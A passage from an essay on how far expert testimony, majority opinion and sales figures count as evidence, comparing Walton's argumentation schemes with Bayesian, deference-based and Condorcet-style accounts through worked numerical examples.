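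Hahn and colleagues also conclude that a partly reliable source can change a listener's confidence only so much, however strong the evidence it reports. Suppose the professor has new data so good that, if she is reliable, she would endorse every accurate wristband and no inaccurate ones. If the man still thinks she is only 60% likely to be reliable, the likelihood ratio rises from 2.3 to just 2.9, and his confidence rises from 69% to 74%. Better data can't raise it further if he has only her word for it. To be more confident, he needs another source or a better reason to trust her.

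To see whether people reason like this, the same researchers gave 97 sixth-form psychology students in South Wales short dialogues in which one person tries to convince another. In one, Dave says that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty experiments found no side effects. He read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from an address at "wowee.com". The students rated how convinced the listener should be from 0 to 10. They gave higher ratings to the better source and to the larger number of experiments, and the two together raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects, as the Bayesian account predicts. This is evidence that people do not just add up points for the source and points for the message. It is weaker evidence for Bayes' theorem, because any rule that multiplies the two would predict the same pattern.

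In two further experiments, Harris and colleagues tested numerical predictions about appeals to experts and found that participants' ratings were broadly consistent with their model.

### Why a list of questions gives no weights

Hahn and Hornikx think Walton's questions are mostly good ones, but they object that the questions come with no guidance on how a listener should use the answers. Nearly every answer is a matter of degree. The professor is fairly credible, somewhat outside her field and slightly compromised, but under the scheme the man can only accept the conclusion or not. The list also gives him no way to judge whether a conflict of interest matters more than a weak trial, or whether several small doubts add up to a large one.

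The list also has no natural end. Walton and his colleagues wondered whether someone who has received good answers to all six questions must accept the expert's claim. Hahn and Hornikx ask what happens if there is a relevant seventh question, such as whether anybody has drugged the expert. Nobody would normally ask this, but the answer would matter. Probabilities can allow for such cases without listing them. When the man says the professor is 75% likely to be honest, the remaining 25% covers every form of dishonesty, including those he has not thought of.

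They also object to the questions for popular opinion. Asking why the majority would be right is sensible, but the scheme was supposed to explain why a majority's opinion is a reason for belief at all. The list also leaves out whether the group's members formed their opinions independently, which matters a great deal.

Schemes of this kind often rest on a rule about what is generally true, and Hahn and Hornikx show that such a rule can hold even when the evidence is irrelevant. Their example is "The sun will rise tomorrow, because cheese contains milk". The sun does generally rise when cheese contains milk, but only because it rises anyway. Endorsements can have the same fault. If 95% of the devices on the market work and a reviewer praises every device, the reviewer is right 95% of the time, but the praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 because working and faulty devices are equally likely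 to receive it.

*Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) raises the more basic problem that if schemes are just patterns people use when they argue, something else has to explain why the conclusions are warranted. Replying that everyone argues this way wouldn't help, since that would itself be an appeal to popularity.

Defenders of schemes answer that the questions have a practical purpose. Walton wanted to help students examine arguments they meet in ordinary life, and a student can learn six questions in an afternoon. Asking the questions also turns up information that a calculation would miss. No formula would have led the man to look up the interview, and after reading it he could no longer cite an expert who said that he could stop pricking his finger.

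Another answer is to use the burden of proof to decide how the questions affect the conclusion. Thomas Gordon, Henry Prakken and Walton did this in a computer model of argument called Carneades. As Hahn and Hornikx describe it, the model treats the expert's credibility and evidence as assumptions, which the person citing the expert must support if someone challenges them. It treats unreliability and disagreement with other experts as exceptions, which the challenger must support. The manufacturer would therefore have to produce the trial if challenged, but the man would have to give evidence of the fee. This is reasonable in a dispute because it is easier to find one instance of dishonesty than to prove there has never been one.

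Carneades then applies a standard of proof. Suppose that the professor's endorsement and the specialists' complaint both survive questioning. Under the weakest standard, one surviving argument in favour is enough, so the man may accept that the wristband is accurate. Under the strictest, no argument against may survive, so he may not accept it. Under the intermediate standard, an argument in favour has to outrank every surviving argument against, but the user has to supply the ranking, which is what the man was hoping to learn. The model can also combine several weak arguments, but only if the user enters a separate argument for every combination, which means more than a thousand for ten pieces of evidence.

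Hahn and Hornikx add that burdens of proof make more sense in a court, which has to reach a verdict, than for someone trying to find out what is true. The man at home with the advertisement has no opponent to bring up the professor's fee. If the fee affects whether he should believe the professor, it does so even when nobody mentions it.

The most serious objection to this view is that nobody knows where the probabilities would come from. Hahn and Hornikx reply that people have used Bayesian methods in difficult real cases. For example, Joseph Kadane and David Schum reconstructed all the evidence from the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti, two Italian anarchists convicted of murder in Massachusetts in 1921. They also changed the probabilities to see which conclusions depended on them.

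The man can do the same on a smaller scale. If he doesn't know whether the chance that the professor is honest is nearer 30% or 90%, he can try both. With the other numbers unchanged, the wristband's chance of being accurate is 57% or 75%, and in either case he should keep pricking his finger. This reply seems good but limited, because he made up the other numbers too. For a new kind of device, he may have to vary so many of them that the result could be almost anything. He would then at least know how little the endorsement had told him, which he could not have learned from a list of answered questions.

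The two accounts are easier to combine than this dispute suggests. Hahn and Hornikx want to keep the schemes but base them on probabilities. They describe a Bayesian network (a diagram of linked probabilities) that covers all six questions. It treats expertise and field as one factor, trustworthiness as another, and the opinions of other experts as further reports. The network also shows when another question is unnecessary. A degree is evidence that the professor is an expert, but if the man already knows that she is one, learning about her degree should not change his mind about the wristband.

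*Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account of argument* (2022) also puts Walton's questions into a Bayesian network, but first rebuilds them using studies of what makes experts reliable. The reason it gives is that much of the existing work on how people should assess appeals to experts has paid too little attention to research on how well experts perform.

### How many laypeople offset one expert

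Walton's two lists have no questions in common, so the man cannot use them to compare the professor with the two million wearers. He also would not know which list to apply to a mixed case, such as an advertisement saying that most diabetes specialists use the wristband. Hornikx, Harris and Boekema (2017), in *How many laypeople holding a popular opinion are needed*, put both appeals on one scale, with a few people who are usually right at one end and many people who are right only slightly more often than not at the other. This let the researchers ask how many laypeople it takes to cancel out one expert.

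Suppose an expert is right a fraction *q* of the time and a layperson a fraction *p* of the time, and that each is as accurate about true claims as about false ones. An expert who is right 80% of the time then endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. In general, the ratio is *q*/(1 − *q*) for an expert's endorsement and *p*/(1 − *p*) for a layperson's.

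If people's opinions are conditionally independent, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. Someone who starts at 50% and hears from one layperson who is right 60% of the time should move to 60%. A second who agrees should raise this to 69%, and a third to 77%. If *n* laypeople reject a claim that the expert endorses, the two sides balance when

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^n = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

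$$n = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)}{\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)}$$

For an expert who is right 80% of the time and laypeople who are right 52.5% of the time, the numerator is ln 4, or 1.386, and the denominator is ln 1.105, or 0.100. This makes *n* 13.9, so about 14 laypeople who disagree with the expert offset the expert's opinion. The prior probability does not appear in the formula, so whatever probability someone starts with, they return to roughly the same one after hearing from the expert and the 14 laypeople.

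Here are the results for other levels of accuracy, rounded to whole people:

| Expert is right | Laypeople right 51% | 52.5% | 55% | 57.5% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 27 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 80% | 35 | 14 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 90% | 55 | 22 | 11 | 7 | 5 |
| 95% | 74 | 29 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| 99.99% | 230 | 92 | 46 | 30 | 23 |

Most of these numbers are surprisingly small, but they grow quickly as the laypeople's accuracy falls toward 50%. At exactly 50%, the laypeople are only guessing, and no number of them can outweigh the expert. Below 50%, they are wrong more often than right, so their rejection of the claim supports the expert.

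The assumption that people are equally good at recognising true and false claims matters because, without it, a person's endorsement and rejection can differ in strength as evidence. The enthusiast from the water machine example endorsed 90% of working machines and 85% of failing ones, so it would take about 19 such endorsements to match one from the expert, whose likelihood ratio was 3. But such enthusiasts reject 10% of working machines and 15% of failing ones, so a rejection makes it noticeably more likely that the machine fails. Three rejections are enough to cancel the expert's endorsement.

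The formula also assumes that laypeople's opinions are independent, which produces absurd results with large crowds. Hornikx and colleagues open with the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union. Members of Parliament who had declared a position favoured staying by a majority of 321, and the public voted to leave by a majority of about 1.3 million. Suppose the question had a correct answer and each member was right 99.99% of the time. By the formula, the public would still outweigh Parliament if each voter was right just 50.06% of the time, but at 49.94% the same vote would be overwhelming evidence for staying. Nobody could measure voters' accuracy that finely, and the voters were not independent, since millions had heard the same speeches and read the same newspapers.

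Hornikx and colleagues say that more laypeople are probably needed when their opinions depend on one another, though the effects of dependence can be complicated. If 14 people are repeating what one neighbour told them, their combined opinion may be no stronger as evidence than the neighbour's alone.

### The experiment

Hornikx and colleagues then tested whether people can intuitively judge how many laypeople it takes to outweigh an expert. They gave 146 Dutch participants five scenarios about plans for nearby towns. In one, a professor of retail marketing who is right about such things 80% of the time says that closing a street to cars will bring the shops more customers. Road workers working in the area, each right 52.5% of the time, say that it will not. Participants had to say how many road workers it would take to outweigh the professor, and could give any number. Across the five scenarios,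 the experts were right between 75% and 99.99% of the time and the laypeople between 51% and 60%.

Participants asked for more laypeople when the expert was more accurate and for fewer when the laypeople were more accurate. As in the table, the expert's accuracy made the most difference when the laypeople were close to guessing. Across the 25 combinations of expert and lay accuracy, the Bayesian predictions explained 54% of the variance in the mean answers, or 91% excluding the experts who were right 99.99% of the time.

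These figures describe how closely the average answers followed the predicted pattern. They do not show that individual participants' answers were correct, or even that the averages were, since the fit would be just as good if every average were half the correct value.

The formula fits near-perfect experts poorly because it requires as many as 230 laypeople to offset one of them, and participants rarely gave an answer above 50. They may not have believed that anyone could be right about city transport 99.99% of the time, which Hornikx and colleagues admit is arguably unrealistic. The order of the scenarios may also have contributed. The near-perfect expert always appeared in the transport scenario, which everyone saw first, before they had any practice with the task.

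The researchers also told participants exactly how accurate everyone was. The man with the wristband would have to estimate how accurate the professor and the two million strangers are.

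## The view that non-experts should defer

Some philosophers think that once the man has found someone who knows far more about the wristband than he does, he should adopt that person's judgment and give his own no weight. People already treat some instruments this way. A parent who guesses that a child has a slight fever, and then reads 39.5°C on the thermometer, accepts the reading and does not average it with the guess. Linda Zagzebski counts even thermometers and satellite navigation systems as authorities, according to a review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

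### Why nobody can check everything

The case for deference starts from how little any one person can check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He doubts he could ever learn enough mathematics to check relativity.

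If a belief were rational only when the believer had the evidence for it, people would become less rational as their society learned more. Hardwig finds this paradoxical and concludes that a belief can be rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons for it.

Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and one group spent another 60 person-years analysing a third of it. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. Most of the theorists could not have run the experiment, and the experimenters were not able to revise the theory.

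Hardwig concludes that being rational sometimes means "refusing to think for oneself". Suppose a town councillor must vote on whether to heat the town's homes with a new type of small nuclear reactor. An engineer tells her that the reactor will shut itself down safely if the pumps fail. She reads about reactors for a weekend and thinks of an objection. On Hardwig's view, she can raise it with the engineer, but he and his colleagues decide whether it is any good, because only they understand the methods involved. She may have to accept that her objection fails even though it still seems good to her.

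A non-expert may refuse to defer to an engineer if she has reason to think that he is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for his colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to another engineer, who could test the argument itself.

Hardwig also says that the councillor's reasons are not evidence that the reactor is safe, since the case for its safety gets no stronger when she hears about it. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, would keep Hardwig's point about dependence but drop this one. That seems right, because the councillor gains evidence even if the total evidence stays the same, as long as the engineer is more likely to vouch for a safe reactor than for an unsafe one.

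### Believe, think it through or suspend judgment

*Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?* (Huemer 2005) compares three ways of approaching a public controversy. "Credulity" means finding out what most experts believe and believing it. "Skepticism" means suspending judgment immediately. "Critical Thinking" means assessing the arguments for yourself and giving no weight to whether an expert accepts them.

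Nobody would choose a measuring device that is right 60% of the time over one that is right 80% of the time. Huemer thinks the same reasoning applies when the less reliable device is your own judgment. If the experts agree, the councillor gains nothing by thinking the question through herself and reaching the same conclusion. If she disagrees with them, she is probably wrong, and if she can't decide, she has probably missed a truth. If the experts are divided, Huemer recommends Skepticism, because she is unlikely to be reliable on a question they couldn't settle.

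He also presents a puzzle for teachers. Suppose a student who has passed a critical thinking course studies a difficult question in ethics and reports the answer. Few professors would adopt it on the student's word. But if critical thinking is that unreliable when the student does it, it is unclear why professors advise the student to rely on it.

Huemer argues against a compromise in which a novice weighs her own opinion together with the experts'. Her opinion should count for less than a typical expert's, he says, so it adds little once she has heard from many of them. And because people tend to overrate their own impressions, including hers could easily do more harm than good. This argument is persuasive when hundreds of experts have spoken, but less so when she has heard from only one, as often happens with a new technology.

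Huemer makes an exception for questions that experts could easily resolve if they were not too biased to try. The novice then needs some reason to believe that ordinary people are less biased. She also has to work out who the experts are and whether they agree, so even Credulity requires some critical thinking about people, though not about the technology.

### Preemption and the accuracy argument

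Preemption means letting an authority's judgment replace one's own reasons instead of weighing it alongside them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea for laws and commands, and Zagzebski applied it to belief. Lackey rejects preemption but explains it in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018) with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver is in a hurry and does not want a fine, but stops because the law requires it. The driver still has the other reasons, but they play no part in the decision.

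Zagzebski thinks that a person may treat someone as an authority after judging conscientiously that doing so is more likely to lead to a true belief than working the question out alone. Raz's argument that preemption improves accuracy is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the engineer is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions about reactors, the councillor is right about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, we would expect:

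| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Councillor right | 54 | 6 |
| Councillor wrong | 36 | 4 |

They disagree on 42 questions, and the engineer is right about 36 of them. If she overrules him every time, her accuracy is her own 60% instead of his 90%. If she overrules him in a random third of these cases, she corrects 2 of his mistakes and rejects 12 of his right answers, which leaves her at 80%.

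To do better than 90%, she has to recognise when he is wrong. Suppose that, when they disagree, he hesitates before 5 of his 6 wrong answers and only 3 of his 36 right ones. If she overrules him whenever he hesitates, she reaches 92%. But if he hesitates before 12 of his right answers instead of 3, the same policy lowers her accuracy to 83%. Because his right answers outnumber his wrong ones by six to one in these disagreements, a warning sign has to be more than six times as common among the wrong ones for overruling him to improve her accuracy.

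Lackey says novices could do better than complete deference by following an authority except when they know, or are certain, that the authority is wrong. This must be true if they really know. Certainty is a less reliable guide, because a novice who has misunderstood reactors may be certain that the engineer is wrong on many of the 36 questions the engineer got right.

Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which subjects predict whether a light will flash red or green. When the light is green 75% of the time, rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on only 75% of trials. If they chose those trials at random, they would be right about 62.5% of the time.

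Lackey's best objection is that none of this requires preemption. The councillor could keep her own opinion and treat the engineer's as strong enough to outweigh it every time. In the table, the engineer is right in 54 of the 58 cases where the two agree (93%) and in 36 of the 42 where they disagree (86%). If she weighs both opinions correctly, she gives the same answers as he does and also learns which are less reliable. The accuracy argument therefore shows that she should not give her own opinion too much weight, but not that she should ignore it.

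Grundmann replies in *Facing Epistemic Authorities* that a non-expert cannot simply give an engineer's opinion enough weight for it to prevail. Suppose the engineer thinks a claim is 55% likely to be true and the non-expert thinks it is 10% likely. If she trusts him twice as much as herself and takes a weighted average, she ends up at 40%, so she disbelieves something he believes. This is a mistake if he has already considered everything she knows, in which case she should move to 55%. But if she knows something he doesn't, stopping below 55% may be correct.

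Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but thinks the accuracy argument fails to establish it. Raz's example was a decision about selling shares, where not deciding has the same result as not selling. With beliefs, one can also suspend judgment. If the councillor believed the engineer only when she independently agreed with him, she would hold 4 false beliefs instead of 10, but also 36 fewer true ones. This is worthwhile only if avoiding a false belief matters more than six times as much as gaining a true one. For an engineer who is right 75% of the time and a councillor who is right 70% of the time, the threshold is only about 1.3 times.

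Keren bases preemption on trust instead. Just as parents who trust a babysitter do not install hidden cameras as a precaution, listeners who trust an expert do not weigh all the evidence themselves. Jäger argues in *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism* that trust does not support preemption. The babysitter example also has a limit. These parents might not look for signs of trouble, but they should not ignore it if they come home early and find the children alone.

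### Bad authorities and discarded evidence

Zagzebski imagines a doctor who prescribes you 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says you could stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey answers that this would again involve weighing the doctor's advice against your own beliefs. The advice seems absurd only in light of your other beliefs about pills, which you were supposed to set aside under preemption.

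This safeguard might not work at all in some communities. Someone who grew up in a cult may conscientiously judge that its leader is the better guide to the truth, because the cult supplied the beliefs behind that judgment. Lackey adds that people who eventually reject an authority may have little else to rely on, since they had no reason to listen to anyone else.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails, because a reason that the doctor's judgment has cancelled can't then count against the doctor. But he thinks an expert's judgment cancels only reasons within the expert's own field. So the patient can still ask how many other doctors disagree, or work out that 4,000 pills an hour is more than one every second.

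Grundmann admits this will not catch every absurd claim, and thinks it shouldn't, because some claims that sound absurd are true. For example, if you added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and held it at an even height all the way round, the gap beneath it would be about 1.9 metres, though most people would expect it to be close to zero.

Lackey's later paper, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, argues that experts who prey on others are a problem for the revised versions of preemption as well as for the original. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower version, which allows laypeople to disagree with authorities in a limited set of cases. Grundmann's version gives a patient some protection, because she can reject a doctor's claim that she is not in pain. But if an abusive doctor tells her that a painful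 examination is standard practice, that is a medical claim, and she might need a second doctor's opinion before rejecting it.

Another objection is that preemption wastes good evidence. Suppose the councillor has correctly worked out that water will circulate through the reactor without pumps because hot water rises, and the engineer then tells her the same thing. On Zagzebski's view, she should now believe it only because he does. If she learns that the engineer forged his degree, she loses the only reason she was using. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), calls Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian" and finds it especially troubling when the novice and the authority already agree. Raz's own account of commands avoids this problem, because it excludes only reasons for disobeying.

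Constantin and Grundmann reply in *Epistemic Authority* that learning what an authority believes gives a novice reason to think that the authority has already evaluated her evidence, and has done it better than she could. If she then added her own reason, she would be counting it twice. The figures of 93% and 86% would also change, since they hold only if the two people's mistakes are unrelated. If the engineer has already considered everything her opinion is based on, he may be right 90% of the time whether she agrees or not. This is a good argument that her own reason shouldn't make her more confident. She should still remember it, though, because she would need it if the engineer's degree turned out to be forged.

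### Deferring about a new technology

Even Grundmann thinks that a novice should set aside her own reasons only if she has no grounds for believing any of the following:

- She has relevant evidence that the expert has not considered.
- The expert's judgment rests on considerations from outside the field.
- The evidence allows more than one rational answer.

He considers such cases unusual, but they are probably common with new technologies. The councillor may know that the proposed site floods, while the engineer has seen only the plans. If no reactor of this design has yet run for ten years, reasonable engineers can also disagree about how its pipes will age.

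If they do differ, Hardwig and Huemer would both have her suspend judgment. But she still has to vote, and postponing the vote keeps the town on its gas boilers for another winter. Lackey would have her treat the engineers as advisers, whose opinions are evidence for her to weigh, as jurors do with rival expert witnesses. An adviser has to be able to answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely because a colleague said so, without knowing anything about the test results. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist cannot explain or defend it. A famous physicist who endorses the reactor purely on a colleague's word cannot explain or defend that endorsement either.

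Lackey adds that a novice can often tell which adviser explains things better, even if she can't tell which is right. This should help the councillor understand the dispute, but a clear and patient adviser can still be wrong.

Deference also requires an expert who has good reasons to convey. Keren points out that a government can give people a reason to drive on the left by ordering them to, but an expert cannot create a reason to believe something by saying it. Being more reliable than the novice is not enough either. If Al is very likely to be wrong about something and Sue, a student, is slightly less likely to be wrong, Al is still not justified in believing her. An engineer who predicts the price of the reactor's heat in 2040 may be in Sue's position. Keren's *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) argues that a person's authority on a question depends on how well-founded their belief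 about it is, in a way that expertise does not.

A question may also fall within several fields. When the councillor asks whether the reactor is safe, the engineer can tell her about the cooling system, a geologist about earthquakes and a doctor about radiation. Each may be tempted to answer the whole question. Satta (2022), in *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, uses Nathan Ballantyne's term "epistemic trespassing" for judging matters outside one's field. He also cites Mikkel Gerken's guideline that experts who do this should say so if listeners might otherwise take their words for expert testimony.

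Grundmann divides fields by their methods instead of their objects. An astrophysicist can predict a comet's return much better than a layperson, but is no better at seeing that it has appeared. Similarly, the engineer can predict how a valve will behave, but the neighbours can hear for themselves whether the plant is noisy. The councillor can defer to a different expert on each part of the safety question, but she then has to combine their answers, and there may be no expert in that.

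After that, the councillor still has to decide how safe is safe enough, which depends partly on values, as Fileva argued about lockdowns. Hardwig included the claim that nuclear power plants are "not safe (enough)" in his list of things he believed without evidence. If the engineer tells the councillor that one accident in 100,000 years is an acceptable risk, she can accept his figure and still disagree that the risk is acceptable, and so can the people who will live beside the reactor.

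## The view that majority opinion can track the truth

In the reactor example, the engineer was right about 90% of yes-or-no questions and the councillor about 60%, so the councillor had good reason to defer to the engineer. But if 101 councillors, each right 60% of the time, form their opinions separately and vote, the majority will be right roughly 98% of the time, so perhaps the engineer should defer to them.

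The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result behind this in the eighteenth century. His jury theorem has three conditions:

- The question is binary, meaning that it offers a choice between two answers, one of them right.
- Each voter is competent, meaning more likely than not to choose the right answer.
- The voters are independent. Once it is fixed which answer is right, one voter's choice tells us nothing about another's.

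If these conditions hold and the voters are equally accurate, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

Dedrick illustrates this with three voters who are each right two-thirds of the time. The probability that all three are right is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/27, which adds 12/27. The majority is therefore right with probability 20/27, or about 74%. It does better than a single voter because it is wrong only when at least two voters are wrong.

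For an odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here are the results for some larger groups:

| Each voter is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 37% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 49% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | 99.9% |

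If 101 voters judge independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right when each voter is right more than half the time, and less likely when each is right less than half the time.

Listeners rarely know whether the members of a crowd are each right more or less than half the time. Suppose someone is 70% sure that the 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, and otherwise thinks they are each right 45% of the time. The majority then has a 64% chance of being right (0.7 × 84% + 0.3 × 16%). With a million voters, this would rise to 70% but no further, because adding voters doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether each one tends to be right.

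### Whether numbers alone are a reason

Dedrick uses the theorem to defend even the blatant appeal to popularity, which infers "it is true" directly from "most people believe it". He thinks critics should check the three conditions instead of calling this a fallacy, since the label often hides what is wrong with an argument.

One of his examples is an advertisement that calls the Chrysler minivan the best-selling van in America. If we count each sale as a vote for the best van, buyers are voting among many options rather than two. Suppose that 40% of buyers choose van A, 35% choose B and 25% choose C, and that everyone who chose B or C thinks A is the worst of the three. Van A is the best-seller, but it would lose a two-way vote against either rival by 60 to 40.

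Another advertisement says that more than 250,000 hairdressers believe in a hair colouring. Dedrick treats this as an appeal to expertise. He would want to know whether most hairdressers agree, what they think of other products, and whether the company has given them an incentive.

David Godden and Douglas Walton think that a good appeal to popularity gets its strength from something other than popularity. Jansen (2020), in *The people want it*, describes Walton's example of a traveller who follows the crowd to find the exit of an unfamiliar railway station. This is reasonable because the people in the crowd look like locals, who would know where the exit is. Walton counts it as an appeal to popularity with the extra premise that the group is in a position to know. Godden replies that an argument that needs this premise cannot justify the basic form, which relies only on the number of believers.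 Jansen (2018), in *Ad populum arguments in a political context*, agrees with Godden about factual claims. If 95% of climate scientists think that the planet is warming, their opinion carries weight because they have done the research.

Godden and Walton disagree about the basic form. Walton considers it weak, but thinks people may accept it provisionally if the claim is uncontroversial and accepting it helps a discussion move on. *Common Knowledge in Argumentation* (Walton and Macagno, 2005) gives the example of a court, which may accept a fact without proof if it is so well known that no reasonable person would dispute it. Godden rejects this exception. According to *Everybody Knows that There Is Something Odd About Ad Populum Arguments* (Herman and Oswald, 2021), he thinks appeals to common knowledge are no better as evidence than appeals to popular opinion. The exception would rarely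 help with new technologies, because the interesting claims about them are usually in dispute.

Godden is right that the number of people who hold a view isn't evidence for it without some premise about those people. But if there are enough of them, the premise can be weak. They don't each have to know the answer the way a commuter knows where the exit is. A single voter who is right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question is barely better than chance, but the majority of 101 such independent voters is right 84% of the time.

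### How to read a poll

The figure of 84% is the majority's chance of being right before anyone has counted the votes. Once we have the count, we can use it to refine this estimate. If all the voters are independent and equally accurate, each vote against a claim cancels one vote for it, so only the margin matters. Suppose that each voter is right 55% of the time and that the claim has a 50% chance of being true before the vote. A vote of 15 to 5 in favor raises that chance to 88%, and so does a vote of 110 to 100, since both have a margin of ten.

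Most people would find a vote of 15 to 5 more convincing than one of 110 to 100. This makes sense if they don't know how accurate the voters are, because a close result suggests that the voters found the question hard. A simple alternative is to add one imaginary vote to each side and use the share in favour as the probability that the claim is true. The first vote then gives 16 out of 22, or 73%, and the second gives 111 out of 212, or 52%. This rule follows from Bayes' theorem if the listener starts with no idea of the answer and assumes that the share of people who believe a claim tends to match its probability of being true.

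In experiments, most people seem to rely on the proportion. American adults learned how a panel had split on a question they could not see, then judged how likely the right answer was to be "true". The first experiment used 18 splits for which the possible rules gave very different answers. Average judgments correlated at 0.92 with the proportion rule and at roughly zero with the margin rule. The proportion rule was also the best fit for about three-quarters of participants. When the panels voted on real trivia statements, about which participants had their own beliefs, a version of the proportion rule that included those beliefs was still the best fit, though for fewer than half of participants.

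The experiments tested how people respond to a poll, not whether they should respond that way. If 55% of ten million people believe something, the proportion rule gives it a 55% chance of being true, while Condorcet's theorem implies that it is almost certainly true. The proportion rule seems safer for large crowds because it does not turn an unverified guess about the crowd's accuracy into near certainty, though it discards some evidence if the crowd is in fact competent and independent.

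### When the public is likely to be above one half

Suppose a baker is thinking of buying a new electric van. She wants to know whether it can finish her 150-kilometre delivery round on one charge in January. Most people in an online poll say it can.

Dedrick thinks she should assume that the group is more likely right than wrong unless the nature of the claim suggests otherwise, much as we assume that people are honest until we have a reason to doubt it. He thinks it is too easy to doubt everyone's competence in general, and that a critic should point to a specific reason for doubt.

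Dedrick uses the claim that intelligent alien civilisations exist as an example of a case where there is a specific reason to reject an appeal to majority opinion. He cites a survey of 26,492 people in 24 countries, in which 61% said they believed in such civilisations. If the rest said no, and each person was independent and right 51% of the time, the odds that they exist would be about 10<sup>100</sup> to 1. Dedrick rejects the appeal because it isn't clear what the evidence on this question is, so we have no reason to think that people are right about it more than half the time.

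On many questions about new technologies, people have opinions but almost nothing to base them on. This would have been true if the poll had asked whether electric vans will revive town centres by 2040. Dedrick's assumption seems too generous for such questions because, as with the referendum, a tiny error in estimating a large crowd's accuracy can make a worthless opinion look decisive.

People can also do worse than guessing if an obvious clue is misleading. Suppose the van's advertised range is 200 kilometres, but this comes from tests in mild weather and cold reduces it by a third. Anyone who has seen only the advertisement will probably think the van can finish the round. Polling more people then makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

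A crowd can still do well even if only some of its members know anything. Dedrick notes that it is usually enough for the group's average accuracy to be above one half. Suppose 10 out of 101 voters have driven the van in winter and are right 95% of the time, while the other 91 are guessing. The majority is right about 82% of the time, because the guesses tend to cancel out. But if the advertisement lowers the guessers' accuracy to 45%, the majority is right only about half the time. So the public's average accuracy is likely to be above one half when a fair number of people have some evidence about the answer and the others do not share a misleading clue.

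### What sales show

The baker might trust sales figures more than a poll, since buyers have risked their own money. But most people buy a van before they have driven one through a winter, so a first purchase shows what the buyer expected, and that expectation may have come from the same advertisement. A second purchase is better evidence because the buyer has tried the van.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of firms order another van after their first winter if the van copes with the cold, and 20% do if it does not. A repeat order has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as an endorsement from an expert who is right 80% of the time. A first order from a firm that has only seen the advertisement has a ratio close to 1, as in the water machine example. A few dozen repeat orders could therefore give the baker better evidence than 50,000 first-time sales.

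Even experienced owners know only what they have had a chance to notice. They can say how far the van goes in January, but if the oldest van is three years old, they can't say whether the battery will last twelve years. Rare dangers are also hard to notice. If one van in 5,000 catches fire each year, nearly every owner can honestly report that nothing has gone wrong.

Some people adopt a product because others have adopted it, and this may be sensible. In a 2018 paper, Jansen mentions a case discussed by Walton and Howard Kahane, in which someone buys a bestseller to join in conversations about it. This buyer gets what they wanted even if the book is bad, so the purchase is weak evidence that the book is good.

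The same thing can happen with vans. As more people in the baker's town buy a particular model, more garages will learn to repair it and more charging points will suit it. This gives her a good reason to buy it too, since a van nobody nearby can repair is not much use to her. But suppose two equally good models use different plugs, and one gets ahead because its maker delivered six months earlier. The town installs chargers for that model, later buyers choose it because of the chargers, and it ends up with most of the market. Its popularity makes it the better choice for the baker but is no evidence that it is better made. Some later buyers may also have copied their neighbours, in which case their purchases add even less.

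### The surprisingly popular answer

If most people in the baker's poll have seen only the advertisement, they will outvote the few who have driven the van in January. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose a way to recover an informed minority's answer. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that is more popular than predicted.

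The main example of a "surprisingly popular" answer comes from asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, probably because they know it is a large and historic city in the state, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this tend to realise that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority, while those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them. As a result, "no" gets a larger share of the vote than people predicted on average, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

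Prelec and colleagues explain why this works by imagining two possible worlds. In the world where Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% of people say it is, and in the world where it is, 90% do. People know these two percentages but not which world they live in. Suppose they also start out thinking the two worlds are equally likely, and treat their own hunch as evidence.

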